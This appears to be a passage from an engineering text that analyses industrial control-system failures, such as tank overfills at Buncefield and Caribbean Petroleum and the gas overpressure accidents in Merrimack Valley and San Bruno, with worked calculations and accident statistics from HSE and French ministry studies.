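After 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 showed no change, although petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour and none was leaving. The discrepancy between the gauge reading and the volume expected from the flow would have grown by about 9 cubic metres a minute. If the software had tolerated a discrepancy of 60 cubic metres, 1 per cent of the tank's capacity, to allow for small instrument errors, it would have raised an alarm by 03:12, almost two and a half hours before the tank overflowed.

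Later versions of Buncefield's gauging software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The installed version had a simpler function that let an operator enter the movement intended for a tank and warned if the level did not change to match. The operators did not use this function as intended, and apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. They would also have needed to know which tank was filling, and they may not have known.

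The full calculation needs a flow reading independent of the level gauge, and Buncefield had no meter of its own on the pipeline feeding Tank 912. The site could still have used a cruder check, which requires only confirmation that the inlet is open and fuel is moving.

A French refinery overfilled a petrol tank on 18 January 2009 despite having a check of this kind. ARIA, the accident database behind the French ministry's study, records that filling began at 02:30, at an average of 630 cubic metres an hour. At 14:23 the tank's floating roof touched a mechanical contact and set off the high-level alarm. The alarm level was 14.6 metres, but the gauge read 10.04 metres. The refinery's procedure required the crew to stop the pumps, but they kept pumping for more than two hours and added about 1,500 cubic metres.

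At 16:45 the gauge reading settled at 11.135 metres, and the control system displayed a message that the tank was filling but its level was not changing. A technician went to check and found petrol in the basin around the tank. About 10 cubic metres had spilled, which is only a minute's flow at the average rate. The message therefore probably kept the spill small, but it came too late to prevent the overflow.

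The check could not have found the faulty gauge any sooner. The gauge read more than 4 metres low, but its reading rose as the tank filled. Subtracting one reading from another cancels a constant error, so the calculated change in volume, V₂ − V₁, was about right even though both volumes were wrong. The check is therefore poor at detecting a constant error, though it works well when a reading stops changing. The reading here did not stop changing until the roof was near the top of the tank, at a real height of roughly 15.7 metres.

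Comparing the two level instruments would have worked much earlier. At 14:23 the alarm contact and the gauge disagreed by more than 4.5 metres, and the refinery had known since 10 January that the gauge was faulty. ARIA does not explain why the crew ignored the alarm. If they believed the gauge, they would have thought the tank had plenty of room. The alarm's separate sensor worked, but the response depended on people who had a false reading in front of them. Assuming that operators miss only one alarm in ten under those conditions would be optimistic.

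Automatic shut-offs avoid this problem. In another refinery accident in ARIA, a very-high-level alarm sounded on a kerosene tank, and a technician pressed the emergency stop for the pumps, but it had no effect. The control system closed the tank's valve automatically, and the kerosene stopped 6 centimetres below the maximum operating level.

### One gauge read in two places at Caribbean Petroleum

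The tanks at Caribbean Petroleum's terminal in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, had neither an independent alarm nor an automatic shut-off. They relied on a float attached to a metal tape. As the float rose, the tape wound up and turned a counter on the side of the tank. A transmitter was supposed to send the same reading to a computer, which displayed the level and calculated the filling rate.

The transmitters often failed, particularly after lightning storms, and Caribbean Petroleum took weeks to replace them. Operators walked round the tanks every hour to read the counters, and a supervisor calculated by hand when each tank would be full. The CSB's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) describes how this manual method failed while a ship was unloading more than 11.5 million gallons of petrol.

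Only one tank was large enough for a whole shipment, and it already held fuel, so the crew had to divide the cargo among several tanks. Shortly after noon on 22 October 2009, they saw that the gauge on Tank 504 had stuck, and they closed its valve. They then sent most of the flow to Tank 409, whose transmitter was out of service. At 6:30 p.m. an operator calculated that Tank 409 would fill between 9 and 10 p.m., during the shift change, so the crew diverted most of the petrol to Tank 411. When Tank 411 was full, at 10 p.m., they reopened Tank 409. The supervisor estimated from the counter on the side of Tank 409 that it would be full at 1 a.m., and he made the same estimate an hour later.

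At midnight the operator started the next round and found a fog of petrol vapour. The cloud eventually covered 107 acres. It ignited at 12:23 a.m. and exploded seven seconds later. The explosion damaged 17 of the terminal's 48 tanks and about 300 homes and businesses. Three people suffered minor injuries.

The CSB calculated that the tank had been overflowing for about 26 minutes, since roughly 11:57 p.m. At 11 p.m. the supervisor had thought the tank would take another two hours to fill, but it overflowed in less than one. The investigators could not determine exactly why, but they thought the gauge might have malfunctioned, the flow from the ship might have varied, or the tank's floating roof might have failed.

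A change in flow seems unlikely to explain the whole error, because petrol would have had to arrive about twice as fast as the supervisor assumed. The CSB put the flow during the overflow at 10,500 barrels an hour, close to the rate earlier in the day, when Tank 409 was taking more than 7,000 gallons a minute, or about 10,000 barrels an hour. Unless the supervisor assumed a much lower rate, the gauge probably read low. At 10,500 barrels an hour, an error of 63 minutes corresponds to about 11,000 barrels, or 9 per cent of the tank.

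He estimated 1 a.m. both times. If he based each estimate on a fresh reading, the gauge must have risen by about the expected amount between 10 and 11 p.m. In that case, an hourly comparison of flow with level would have shown no discrepancy, as with the French tank. This may also be why the crew caught the stuck gauge on Tank 504 but not the error on Tank 409.

A running total of the whole delivery would have been a better check. The CSB estimated the spill at 4,618 barrels by subtracting the amount accounted for in the tanks from the 261,878 barrels the ship had pumped. The crew could have done a similar calculation during the night, using the ship's figures and the levels an inspector had measured by hand before filling began.

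Reading the counter on the tank bypassed the broken transmitter but did not provide a second gauge, because the counter relied on the same float and tape. When the CSB released its findings, investigator Vidisha Parasram called this the company's only control against overfilling. She said that several layers of protection, such as an independent alarm or an automatic shut-off, would most likely have prevented the release.

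The terminal recorded eight overfills between 1992 and 1999, about one a year. Shut-offs with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 on all the tanks would have reduced that to about one a century, if the company had maintained them better than its transmitters.

### Backup probes above the top of the wall at Taum Sauk

Three days after Buncefield, on 14 December 2005, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overflowed while pumps were filling it. The water washed away part of the embankment, and the reservoir emptied down the mountainside. The sensors that measured the water level had shifted out of position and read low, so the pumps kept running. Separate backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they were higher than the lowest part of the reservoir's wall, so water ran over the wall before it could reach them.

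The backup probes were independent of the faulty sensors in the usual sense, but they were useless because they were set above the point of overflow. A trip set that high has a PFD of 1, even if its electronics never fail. Wetting the probes by hand would show that they could stop the pumps, but only a survey of their height against the wall would reveal that they were too high. An error in the other direction is much safer. In the French kerosene tank, the very-high-level sensor was 8 centimetres below its intended position, so it acted early.

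Tests can also miss a fault in the main gauge. *SAPREF Tank Overfill* (2023), a presentation from SAPIA, the South African petroleum industry's association, describes a tank whose upgraded gauge had passed its tests at low levels. The first time the tank filled above its normal range, the gauge lost its reading. It recovered four and a half hours later but remained erratic.

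## Gas pressure controllers that acted on false readings

On 13 September 2018, gas regulators in Lawrence, Massachusetts, let high-pressure gas into a low-pressure network, causing fires and explosions that damaged 131 buildings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, tested the regulators and found that they worked as designed. Its report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), explains that they were measuring the pressure in a main that a work crew had just disconnected, so the measured pressure could not recover however far they opened.

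A gas regulator is a controller and a valve in one device. It measures downstream pressure through a sensing line, a narrow pipe that leads to the main, and opens further when the pressure falls below the set point. The network in Lawrence ran at 12 inches of water column (about 0.43 psi). Gas reached the regulators at about 75 psi, roughly 170 times that pressure.

### How a false low reading opens a valve

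Suppose a regulator uses the proportional and integral terms described earlier, with a set point of 12 inches. The real pressure is 12 inches and the valve is 40 per cent open. Kp is 2 percentage points per inch, and Ki is 1 percentage point per inch per minute. Somebody then isolates the stretch of main that the sensing line measures, and the gas in it gradually escapes. After t minutes:

reading = 12 × e^(−t/5)

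error = 12 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

Adding the two terms to the original 40 per cent gives the valve opening:

opening = 40 + 12 × t − 36 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

| Minutes | Reading (inches) | Error (inches) | Proportional term | Integral term | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 52% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 68% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 30.1 | 87% |
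| 7.3 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 100% |

The valve is fully open after a little over seven minutes, well before the reading reaches zero. The proportional term alone would have opened it to only 64 per cent. The integral term keeps growing because the extra gas never corrects the reading. That gas goes into the live network, where the regulator does not measure it.

Many gas regulators use a spring and a diaphragm and have no integral term. They can still open fully if a small drop in pressure moves the valve through its whole travel.

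The effect on the real pressure can also be estimated. Gas expanding from 75 psi to less than 1 psi reaches the speed of sound inside the valve, so the flow depends on the opening and hardly at all on the pressure downstream. If flow is proportional to opening, the fully open valve passes 2.5 times the original amount. Household burners draw gas roughly in proportion to the square root of the pressure, so they take 2.5 times as much only when the pressure is 2.5² times as high:

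12 × 2.5² = 75 inches, or 2.7 psi

This assumes that one regulator supplies the whole network and that nothing leaks or breaks, but it shows how a valve already almost half open can raise the pressure sixfold.

### The disconnected main in Merrimack Valley

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, supplied Lawrence and two neighbouring towns through 14 regulator stations. The company was replacing its cast-iron mains, which dated from the early 1900s, with plastic ones. By late 2016 it had laid a plastic main along South Union Street, which it connected to the network while keeping the iron one in service. The sensing lines from the Winthrop Avenue regulator station still led to the iron main. This caused no trouble while the two mains were joined, because both had the same pressure.

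On the day of the accident, a crew was working half a mile north of the station. Shortly before 4 p.m. they closed the valves on a 2-inch pipe between the two mains and then cut it, which took the iron main out of service. They followed their instructions exactly. Crews on the project had completed 12 similar connections, but this was the first that involved abandoning the iron main.

The regulators began to open further when the pressure in the iron main had dropped by only about a quarter of an inch, according to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), published during the investigation, and they ended up fully open. Within minutes the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main climb above the expected range, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand. While the crew was plugging the leak, they heard sirens and saw smoke rising in several directions.

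The other 13 stations presumably reduced their flow as the pressure rose, since their sensing lines were still connected. But a regulator can only stop adding gas, so these stations could not remove the excess that another station was letting in.

In a low-pressure network, homes have no regulators of their own, so gas reaches appliances at the same pressure as in the main. Most of the damage came from fires that started at appliances, though gas explosions destroyed several houses. An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and the authorities asked more than 50,000 to leave their homes. Columbia Gas cut off 10,894 customers, and most of those in the three towns waited until December to get their gas back.

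### What the control room saw

NiSource monitored the network from Columbus, Ohio. Its SCADA system displayed pressures and raised alarms, but the operators there could not open or close any valves.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 | SCADA records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 | First high-pressure alarm, at 15.02 inches |
| 4:05 | Second high-pressure alarm, at 16.94 inches in Andover |
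| 4:06 | Operator telephones the on-call technician |
| 4:07 | Alarm for a rapid change in pressure |
| 4:08 | Alarm for reaching the maximum allowable pressure |
| 4:11 | First emergency call from a resident |
| 4:16 | Technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | Technician at Winthrop Avenue finds the open regulators and isolates them |
| 5:19 | Pressure near the work site measures 2.5 psi |
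| 7:24 | Crews finish closing the network's main valves |

The delay came from the alarms rather than the operator, who responded within two minutes. The first alarm sounded seven minutes after the recorded rise in pressure. The alarm for rapid change, which should have sounded first, came three minutes after the ordinary high-pressure alarm. The alarms also did not show which station was at fault, so three technicians set out to check all 14. The one who reached Winthrop Avenue recognised the problem from the roar of the gas.

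At 5:19 the pressure was still almost six times normal, even though the faulty station had been shut for most of an hour, so the peak was probably higher.

Remote control of the valves would have shortened the accident, but it might not have prevented the first fires. At 4:06 an operator would have had to either guess which station to close or shut down all 14, which would have put out pilot lights in thousands of homes. Someone watching a gauge beside the Winthrop Avenue regulators could have acted sooner. NTSB investigators heard that Columbia Gas used to post technicians at stations during such work but had stopped. NiSource denied that such a policy had ever existed, and the investigators found no document to settle the matter.

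### Why the backup regulator opened too

Gas at each station passed through two regulators in series. The worker regulator controlled the pressure, and the monitor regulator was meant to take over if the worker stuck open. Each regulator had its own sensing line, but at Winthrop Avenue both lines led to the same iron main, so both regulators opened when the crew cut off that main.

The backup could help against a jammed valve or a single broken sensing line, but it was certain to fail (a PFD of 1) when both lines measured a false pressure in the main. The station still complied with federal rules, which required that no single incident "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle" should disable both devices. Disconnecting a main half a mile away is also a single incident, but it is easy to overlook when the rule's examples are explosions and vehicles.

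In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, Southern Union Gas isolated a section of cast-iron main that contained the regulators' sensing lines. The pressure in the section fell to zero, the regulators opened, and gas at 20 psi entered a network that normally ran at less than half a psi. Excess pressure reached more than 750 customers' supply lines, but nobody died. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a sensing line, and the fires that followed destroyed 12 buildings. Regulators in series can also fail together without any measurement fault. In January 2018, a NiSource crew in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, found that debris on the seats of both regulators at one station had let the pressure rise to 2 psi.

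After an excavation crew narrowly missed a sensing line in Kentucky in 2014, NiSource had warned in a notice that a regulator would open if its sensing line broke or was otherwise interrupted, and had mentioned the risk of a "catastrophic event". But the precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

Some employees also knew that this station needed attention. In October 2016 a construction leader wrote in an email that the crew would eventually move the sensing lines to the new pipe, but nobody issued a work order for the move. The engineer who planned the project relied mainly on computer maps that did not show sensing lines, and the department that maintained the regulators did not take part in the project reviews.

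NiSource partly blamed the city for suspending the work, because almost all the staff on the project changed during the delay. The NTSB disagreed, saying the same work order would have caused the same accident two years earlier. The company's argument depends on the original staff remembering a step that was missing from their instructions. They might have remembered it, but relying on memory was a poor safeguard for a network serving thousands of homes.

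### The Milpitas terminal and the pipe at San Bruno

Eight years before the Lawrence accident, valves on a California gas pipeline opened after an electrical fault. The backup valves worked, but the pipe burst anyway.

On 9 September 2010, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) employees were working on a back-up power supply at the company's Milpitas terminal. Line 132, which starts there, is one of three pipelines that carry all the gas used in San Francisco and on the peninsula to its south. At 3:36 and 4:03 p.m., a technician called the control room to ask whether valves on the incoming lines would close if they failed, and whether the gas could bypass the station. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E, cites these calls as evidence that nobody had worked out the work's effects in advance.

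The regulating valves opened at 5:22 p.m. Published accounts differ on the exact fault. The NTSB (2010) stated in its preliminary report that the power supply delivered about 7 volts instead of the 24 the equipment needed, and that the valve for Line 132 lost its signal. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) first wrote that the valve then opened fully, "as it was designed to do". CPUC later described a short circuit that cut power to the pressure-measuring devices.

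These failures occur at opposite ends of the control loop. When a pressure transmitter loses power, its signal drops, and a controller that treats the signal as accurate opens the valve to correct a low pressure that does not exist. When the valve loses the controller's command, it moves to the position its designers chose. In both cases the valve opens although the pressure in the pipe is normal.

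The backup valves at Milpitas, called monitor valves, did not depend on the failed electrical supply. PG&E's *Stipulations of Fact* (2012), a list the company accepted in proceedings before the state commission, records that the monitor valves were pneumatic and the regulating valves electrically actuated. The monitor valves limited the rise in pressure but let it exceed the 375 psi at which PG&E normally capped the line. The highest pressure in the list is 396 psi, measured by hand.

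Workers at the terminal did not realise that the valves had opened until an operator told them at 5:25. Over the next 20 minutes they and the operator agreed to lower the set points of the monitor valves. When the pressure stayed high, the control room also reduced the pressure in the lines feeding the terminal. At 6:11 Line 132 burst in a residential part of San Bruno, about 39 miles from Milpitas. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

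### How the NTSB weighed the pipe against the pressure

The pressure at the break was about 386 psi, only 3 per cent above PG&E's operating limit. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, notes that this was below the 400 psi PG&E considered the maximum allowable. According to the news site BTW Media, investigators concluded that this pressure would not have threatened a properly built pipe.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the NTSB identified two parts to the probable cause: poor quality control in 1956, when PG&E installed a substandard section of pipe with a visible flaw in a welded seam, and an inspection programme that failed to find the defective section. The flaw grew over the years until the pipe burst during the pressure increase. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB mentioned the electrical work only as the source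 of that increase.

The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that board members at the hearing thought the pipe was bound to fail sooner or later. A 2008 test also suggests this. Following a detailed plan, PG&E deliberately raised the pressure in the system to 400 psi. If that pressure reached the defective section, the pipe withstood more in 2008 than it did in 2010, as one would expect if the crack was growing.

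The defect therefore made the burst possible, and the control fault probably determined when it happened. Had the valves stayed in position that evening, eight people might have lived, but the flawed pipe would have remained in the ground, undetected. At Lawrence, by contrast, the pressure rose to several times its normal level, more than even sound pipes and ordinary household appliances could withstand.

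The NTSB criticised the planning of the electrical work, but it also faulted the control system. In another of its letters, it found that critical components at Milpitas were "susceptible to single-point failures".

### Keeping a false reading from becoming an accident

A slam-shut valve closes when the pressure passes a limit and stays closed until somebody resets it. At Winthrop Avenue, such a valve would have worked only if it had measured the pressure in the live network. If its sensing line had led to the iron main, it would have stayed open, as the two regulators did. The best place to measure is therefore close to the customers, or at least on a different pipe from the one where the regulators measure. A false trip, however, cuts off the gas, and technicians must then visit every home before restoring it.

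Relief valves avoid the interruption by venting excess gas into the open air. A simple relief valve responds to the pressure at its own inlet, so it needs no sensing line, but it must sit on a pipe that will stay in service. It must also be large enough, because a valve that is too small would only slow the rise in pressure. In the worked example, the open regulator supplies 2.5 times what the customers use at normal pressure, so the relief valve has to vent 1.5 times what they use.

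After the accident, Columbia Gas replaced the low-pressure network with a high-pressure one, in which every home has its own regulator with built-in overpressure protection. This makes one mistake at a station much less likely to endanger a whole town. The NTSB asked PHMSA to require low-pressure networks to have protection that no single error or equipment failure can defeat.

A mechanical stop can limit how far a regulator opens. If the valve in the example could open no further than 60 per cent, the flow would rise by half and the pressure would reach 12 × 1.5² = 27 inches, which is more than double the normal pressure but far below 75. The stop must let through enough gas for the coldest day of winter, so it gives the least protection in mild weather. A temporary limit can be much tighter. The NTSB pointed out that PG&E could have locked the regulating valves at Milpitas in a set position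 during the electrical work, or lowered the pressure upstream.

Engineers must also decide whether a valve should open, close or stay where it is when its signal disappears. Closing a valve on a line that supplies a city causes an emergency of its own. Leaving it in place works until demand changes. Opening it keeps customers supplied and can be a reasonable choice if an independent backup limits the pressure to a level the pipe can withstand. PG&E had such a backup but was mistaken about how much pressure its pipe could withstand.

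The control system has to recognise the loss before it can respond. This is fairly easy with an electronic transmitter, because a dead signal is recognisable, as in the tank example. It is harder with a gas-filled sensing line, because zero pressure in a disconnected main looks the same as zero pressure in a live one. The valve's position can help distinguish them. If a regulator has been wide open for a minute and the pressure is still falling, either the main has broken or the reading is false, and the valve should close in both cases.

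## How faults get into control systems, according to British and French accident analyses

In Lawrence, the regulators worked as designed, but the plan for the job ignored their sensing lines. At Buncefield, installers left the padlock off a high-level switch that could have worked. Public investigations examine such accidents one at a time, so they cannot show which kind of mistake is more common. Finding out requires a count of many accidents, including small ones. HSE published such a count in 1995, and the French Ministry of Ecology has since analysed accidents involving sensors, then control logic and control rooms, then valves and other actuators.

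### Thirty-four incidents in Britain

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet for people who design, make, install or use control systems. It first appeared in 1995, and HSE kept its incident analysis unchanged in the second edition because it considered the findings still valid. The booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more. The 12 include a fatal crushing, an amputation, several gas releases and a drilling rig that listed, so the sample extends beyond process plants.

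HSE assigned the primary cause of each incident to one stage in the control system's life. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a notice for facilities managers, gives the percentages, from which the numbers of incidents can be calculated.

| Stage | What people do at this stage | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the system must do | 44% | 15 |
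| Changes after commissioning | Alter a system already in service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | Choose equipment and write programs | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | Run, test and repair the system | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | Fit the system and start it up | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of the failures were present before operation began. This figure combines failures in specification with those in design and implementation. Including installation and commissioning, which also come before normal operation, raises the share to 65 per cent.

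Thirty-four incidents are too few to give precise percentages. Even if HSE had drawn them at random from all control-system failures, the true share due to specification could plausibly lie between 29 and 61 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The order of the causes is also uncertain. HSE attributed 15 incidents to specification and 7 to later changes. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. If HSE had attributed four of the 15 specification incidents to later changes instead, the two causes would have tied.

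The sample was probably not random either. HSE says the booklet is meant to raise awareness by using real incidents to show that obvious defects could have been prevented. A missing requirement illustrates this better than a relay that fails without warning, so random hardware failures may make up a smaller share of the booklet's incidents than of those in industry.

Engineers still rely on the booklet. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls it one of the most cited publications on functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with trips and similar safeguards. Prompted by its approaching thirtieth anniversary, Hodgins (2024) asks in *Design and implementation of safety systems* whether the industry has brought such errors under control, and thinks there is still work to do.

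### Faults in the specification

A specification can be wrong even when every component works. *Chapter 33. Control*, in *What Went Wrong?*, a collection of cases by the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, gives an example. A plant used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm to warn when a back-up supply was needed. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm they had specified detected only low pressure.

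Sometimes the instrument is suitable but nobody has specified what should happen when its reading becomes dangerous. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation Part 1/3*, the 2012 study of sensors, describes a case at a pharmaceutical plant in June 2003. The instructions for a reaction specified a temperature of 15 to 20°C. A technician began heating the reactor with steam and went to work on another device. Within ten minutes the mixture had reached 56°C. The technician then turned off the steam and the stirrer, but the mixture lost heat more slowly without stirring. At about 70°C the pressure burst a safety disc, and 400 litres escaped.

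The reactor had temperature and pressure sensors, but neither had an alarm, and no controller regulated the temperature. The only temperature limit was 150°C. The reactor was not dedicated to this reaction, and its safeguards were unsuitable for it.

A limit can also be set at the wrong level relative to other equipment. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation Part 2/3*, which followed in 2014, describes a propane delivery in August 2012. Two of the ship's compressors ran instead of one to speed up unloading, and the pressure in a storage tank rose from 9.2 to 10.9 bar in 35 minutes. The relief valves then opened for 30 seconds. The high-pressure alarm could not have given a warning because it was set above the pressure at which the valves opened, much as the backup probes at Taum Sauk were above the lowest part of the wall.

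The company later set one alarm at 10.4 bar and another at 10.7. At that evening's average rate of rise, the lower alarm would give about ten minutes' warning:

(10.9 − 10.4) ÷ (1.7 ÷ 35) ≈ 10 minutes

The upper one would give about four minutes.

Timing inside a programmable system can matter as well. In January 2009, dimethyl sulphate, a highly toxic liquid, leaked from a loosely clamped flange at a chemical plant. A worker pressed the emergency stop button, but the automatic shutdown did not start. The company found that the worker had released the button too soon for the system's cycle, which lasted a tenth of a second. An industrial computer of this kind typically reads its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and then starts again. If it reads the button once in each cycle of length T, a press of shorter duration d can fall between two readings:

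chance that the system registers the press = d / T

A press lasting 0.06 seconds would therefore register 60 per cent of the time. A technician who tested the button with a long, firm push would find nothing wrong. The company replaced all its emergency buttons with ones that lock when pressed.

Designers also commonly fail to allow for repairs. At a chemical plant in April 2006, a faulty pressure sensor gave a false reading, and the control system closed the valves that supplied steam and sulphur dichloride to the heater of a distillation column. When the sensor was disconnected for maintenance, the steam valve opened. The heater's temperature rose from 24 to 120°C in half an hour, and sulphur dichloride leaked out and reacted with moisture to form hydrogen chloride. The unit downstream was idle for 18 days. The French Ministry of Ecology attributes the accident to the design of the control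 system, which did not allow for a missing sensor.

### Changes after commissioning

A correct specification can become wrong when somebody alters the plant. At one French chemical site, two compactors each supplied zirconium tetrachloride to a single storage tank. The company later modified the pipework so that a compactor could feed several tanks, but did not update the safety instruments to match.

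On 10 January 2007, both compactors were filling the same tank. At 00:50 the pressure burst the tank's rupture disc, a thin plate that breaks to protect the tank. The tank's pressure instruments could act on the first compactor but not on the second, which kept running for another hour. About 800 kilograms escaped, and a cloud of hydrogen chloride formed during the clean-up. Pressure alarms had sounded repeatedly, but the operators trusted the scale, which had drifted and showed 132 tonnes in a tank that could hold 150.

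The French Ministry of Ecology presents this accident as an example of operators' overconfidence, although it also blames the poorly managed modification. Under HSE's scheme, the accident could equally well be attributed to a change after commissioning. If a trip had been connected to both compactors, the operators' trust in the scale would have mattered much less.

Replacing the control system creates similar risks. In July 2009 another French plant moved to a new system, but nobody transferred the recommended water flow for a gas scrubber, which washes ammonia out of waste gas. The scrubber started at its minimum flow, which was too low for the rate of production, and 2.5 kilograms of ammonia escaped. Plants are supposed to catch such omissions through management of change, a review required before anyone alters equipment, software, settings or procedures. The review also needs to cover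 apparently routine work, such as editing a pipeline system's database while the system is running.

### Missing sensors and restarts

The French Ministry of Ecology found 640 accidents involving sensors among 20,329 at regulated industrial sites. It focused on the 345 in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, food processing, refining and metals, where automation is common. In 43 per cent of these, the plant had no suitable sensor.

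The ministry's analysts counted a sensor as missing only if the accident record listed it as missing and the company planned to install one afterwards. Without this rule, they could have claimed that an extra instrument might have prevented almost any accident. But the rule makes the count depend on how companies respond, because an accident is excluded if the company blames a worker and does not plan to install a sensor.

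The study also compares sensor accidents with accidents in general, using an "influence factor":

R = s / (s + c)

Here s is the percentage of sensor accidents that share some feature, and c is the percentage of all accidents in the same sector that share it. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally common in both groups. The formula can be rearranged to show how many times more common it is among sensor accidents:

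s / c = R / (1 − R)

For accidents during shutdown or restart, R was above 0.75 in all four sectors, so these phases were more than three times as common among sensor accidents as among accidents in general. For accidents while a refinery was already shut down, R was above 0.92, a factor of more than 11. But refining contributed only about 30 of the 640 sensor accidents, so a few cases could change that figure substantially.

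Companies seem to choose and maintain sensors mainly for normal operation, according to the French Ministry of Ecology. Maintenance can also leave instruments disconnected, damaged or dirty, and nobody may notice until the restart. In August 2009, for example, a chemical plant restarted a refrigeration system the day after somebody removed a pressure transmitter. Control of the ammonia pressure failed, a safety valve opened, and 200 kilograms of ammonia escaped. Twenty-four people felt unwell.

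### Control systems that keep running with a fault

The second French study examines what happens between the sensor and the valve, including control hardware and software, the links between them, the screens, and the operators who use them. The French Ministry of Ecology found 325 relevant accidents up to the end of 2012. The plant had too little automation in 50 of them, and something in the existing system or its supervision failed in the other 275. More than half of the accidents happened outside normal operation.

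The ministry traced 102 of the 275 failures directly to hardware or software. In more than half of these cases, the component kept running but did something wrong, which is harder for an operator to notice than if it had stopped completely.

A gas alarm at a cosmetics factory failed on 2 May 2012 while a lorry was delivering dimethyl ether, a flammable gas shipped as a liquid. The delivery hose was made of an unsuitable material, and it swelled and leaked. The gas detectors quickly reached the top of their range and sent an "off-scale" signal, which should have started the emergency response. Because of a defect in its electronic cards, the central unit treated the signal as a sensor fault and took no action. An operator happened to notice the leak and alerted the driver, who closed the valve on the lorry's tank.

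Treating an impossible reading as a fault is sensible for many instruments, such as the level transmitter in the example tank. But a large gas leak can push a gas detector's reading off the scale. If the control system cannot distinguish a leak from a broken sensor, it should respond as if there is a leak. At worst, this causes an unnecessary evacuation, whereas treating a real leak as a sensor fault can leave people in a flammable cloud.

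The manufacturer had identified the defect in 2008 and produced new cards and software, but it had not recalled every affected card. The factory had not changed its cards since 2001. The French Ministry of Ecology classifies the accident as a component failure and also lists it as an example of poor maintenance. If HSE had included the accident, it would have had to choose one primary cause, and it could reasonably have chosen either the original design or the maintenance.

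Programming faults made up 20 per cent of the root causes in this study. At a chemical plant in February 2002, a programming error meant that bypassing a low-level alarm also bypassed the high-level alarm. A flow meter on the nitric acid line was also giving wrong readings, and a valve opened even though the reactor already had enough acid. The operator missed several other alarms over 20 minutes. The reaction overheated, and a reddish cloud of nitrogen oxides escaped before the emergency system diluted and drained the mixture.

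In another case, the program could not handle a small fault elsewhere. At a biogas plant in March 2010, a bad connection at the end of a valve's travel blocked the automatic system that directed the gas. Production continued, but the system could neither transfer the gas nor send it to the flare. The operator could not override the system from the control room and had to open valves by hand, one of which was stiff. Meanwhile, 600 kilograms of biogas escaped through a safety valve.

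According to the French Ministry of Ecology, many such faults arise because the outside firms that write the programs do not fully understand the process. Companies may also cut testing short to resume production. The ministry recommends involving operators in the specification. It also recommends testing start-ups, emergency shutdowns and the loss of individual components before a system enters service.

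### What counts as a monitoring error

The other 173 of the 275 failures (63 per cent) were "monitoring errors", in which an operator failed to notice, understand or respond properly to what was happening. The ministry's definition includes many accidents in which the operators could not have seen the problem, so the figure may not contradict HSE's emphasis on specification.

On 3 March 2005, 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped into the open air in ten minutes from furnaces at a chemical plant that made potassium sulphate. Two instruments measured the gas pressure at the furnace outlet. One was badly calibrated, and its false reading made the control system close the valve through which the gas normally left. A neighbour saw the cloud and told the plant.

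Comparing the two instruments would have revealed the drift, but the control room had no way to do this and no alarm for this pressure. The plant later added an alarm for differences between the readings. The French Ministry of Ecology classifies the accident as an error of perception, a type of monitoring error, but also lists it among accidents caused by missing or unsuitable alarm programming, so any figure for "human error" that includes it needs careful interpretation.

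Such cases are common enough to change the overall result. Perception problems accounted for half of the 173 monitoring errors, and in nearly 80 per cent of those the operator lacked information needed to understand the situation or make the right decision:

173 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 69 accidents

Moving these 69 from the monitoring category to join the 102 component failures gives 171 technical failures out of 275, or 62 per cent. Monitoring errors fall to 38 per cent, almost exactly reversing the original proportions.

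Not all 69 accidents resulted from design faults. In some, operators lacked information because equipment had broken down. At a power station in September 2011, for example, fuel oil flowed into a channel leading to the sea. Control room staff did not detect it because both instruments that measured oil in the channel had been out of service for a week. The designers had provided the right instruments, but maintenance had failed to keep them in service.

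HSE's *Explosion and fire at Shell, Stanlow. 20th March 1990* reports that before an explosion at the British site, reactor pressure was measured but did not appear on the display the operators were using. If it had, they could have noticed the abnormal rise sooner and might have had time to act.

Operators' mistakes in interpreting information accounted for more than a quarter of the monitoring errors, and design can contribute to these mistakes too. In May 2011 a French refinery was replacing the level sensors on its fuel tanks. In cold weather the new sensors produced many false high-level alarms. A tank that was already full then received more fuel by mistake, and the operator did not recognise its genuine alarm among the false ones from neighbouring tanks. A worker on a round found the overflow at about 5 a.m., after roughly 1,000 cubic metres had spilled.

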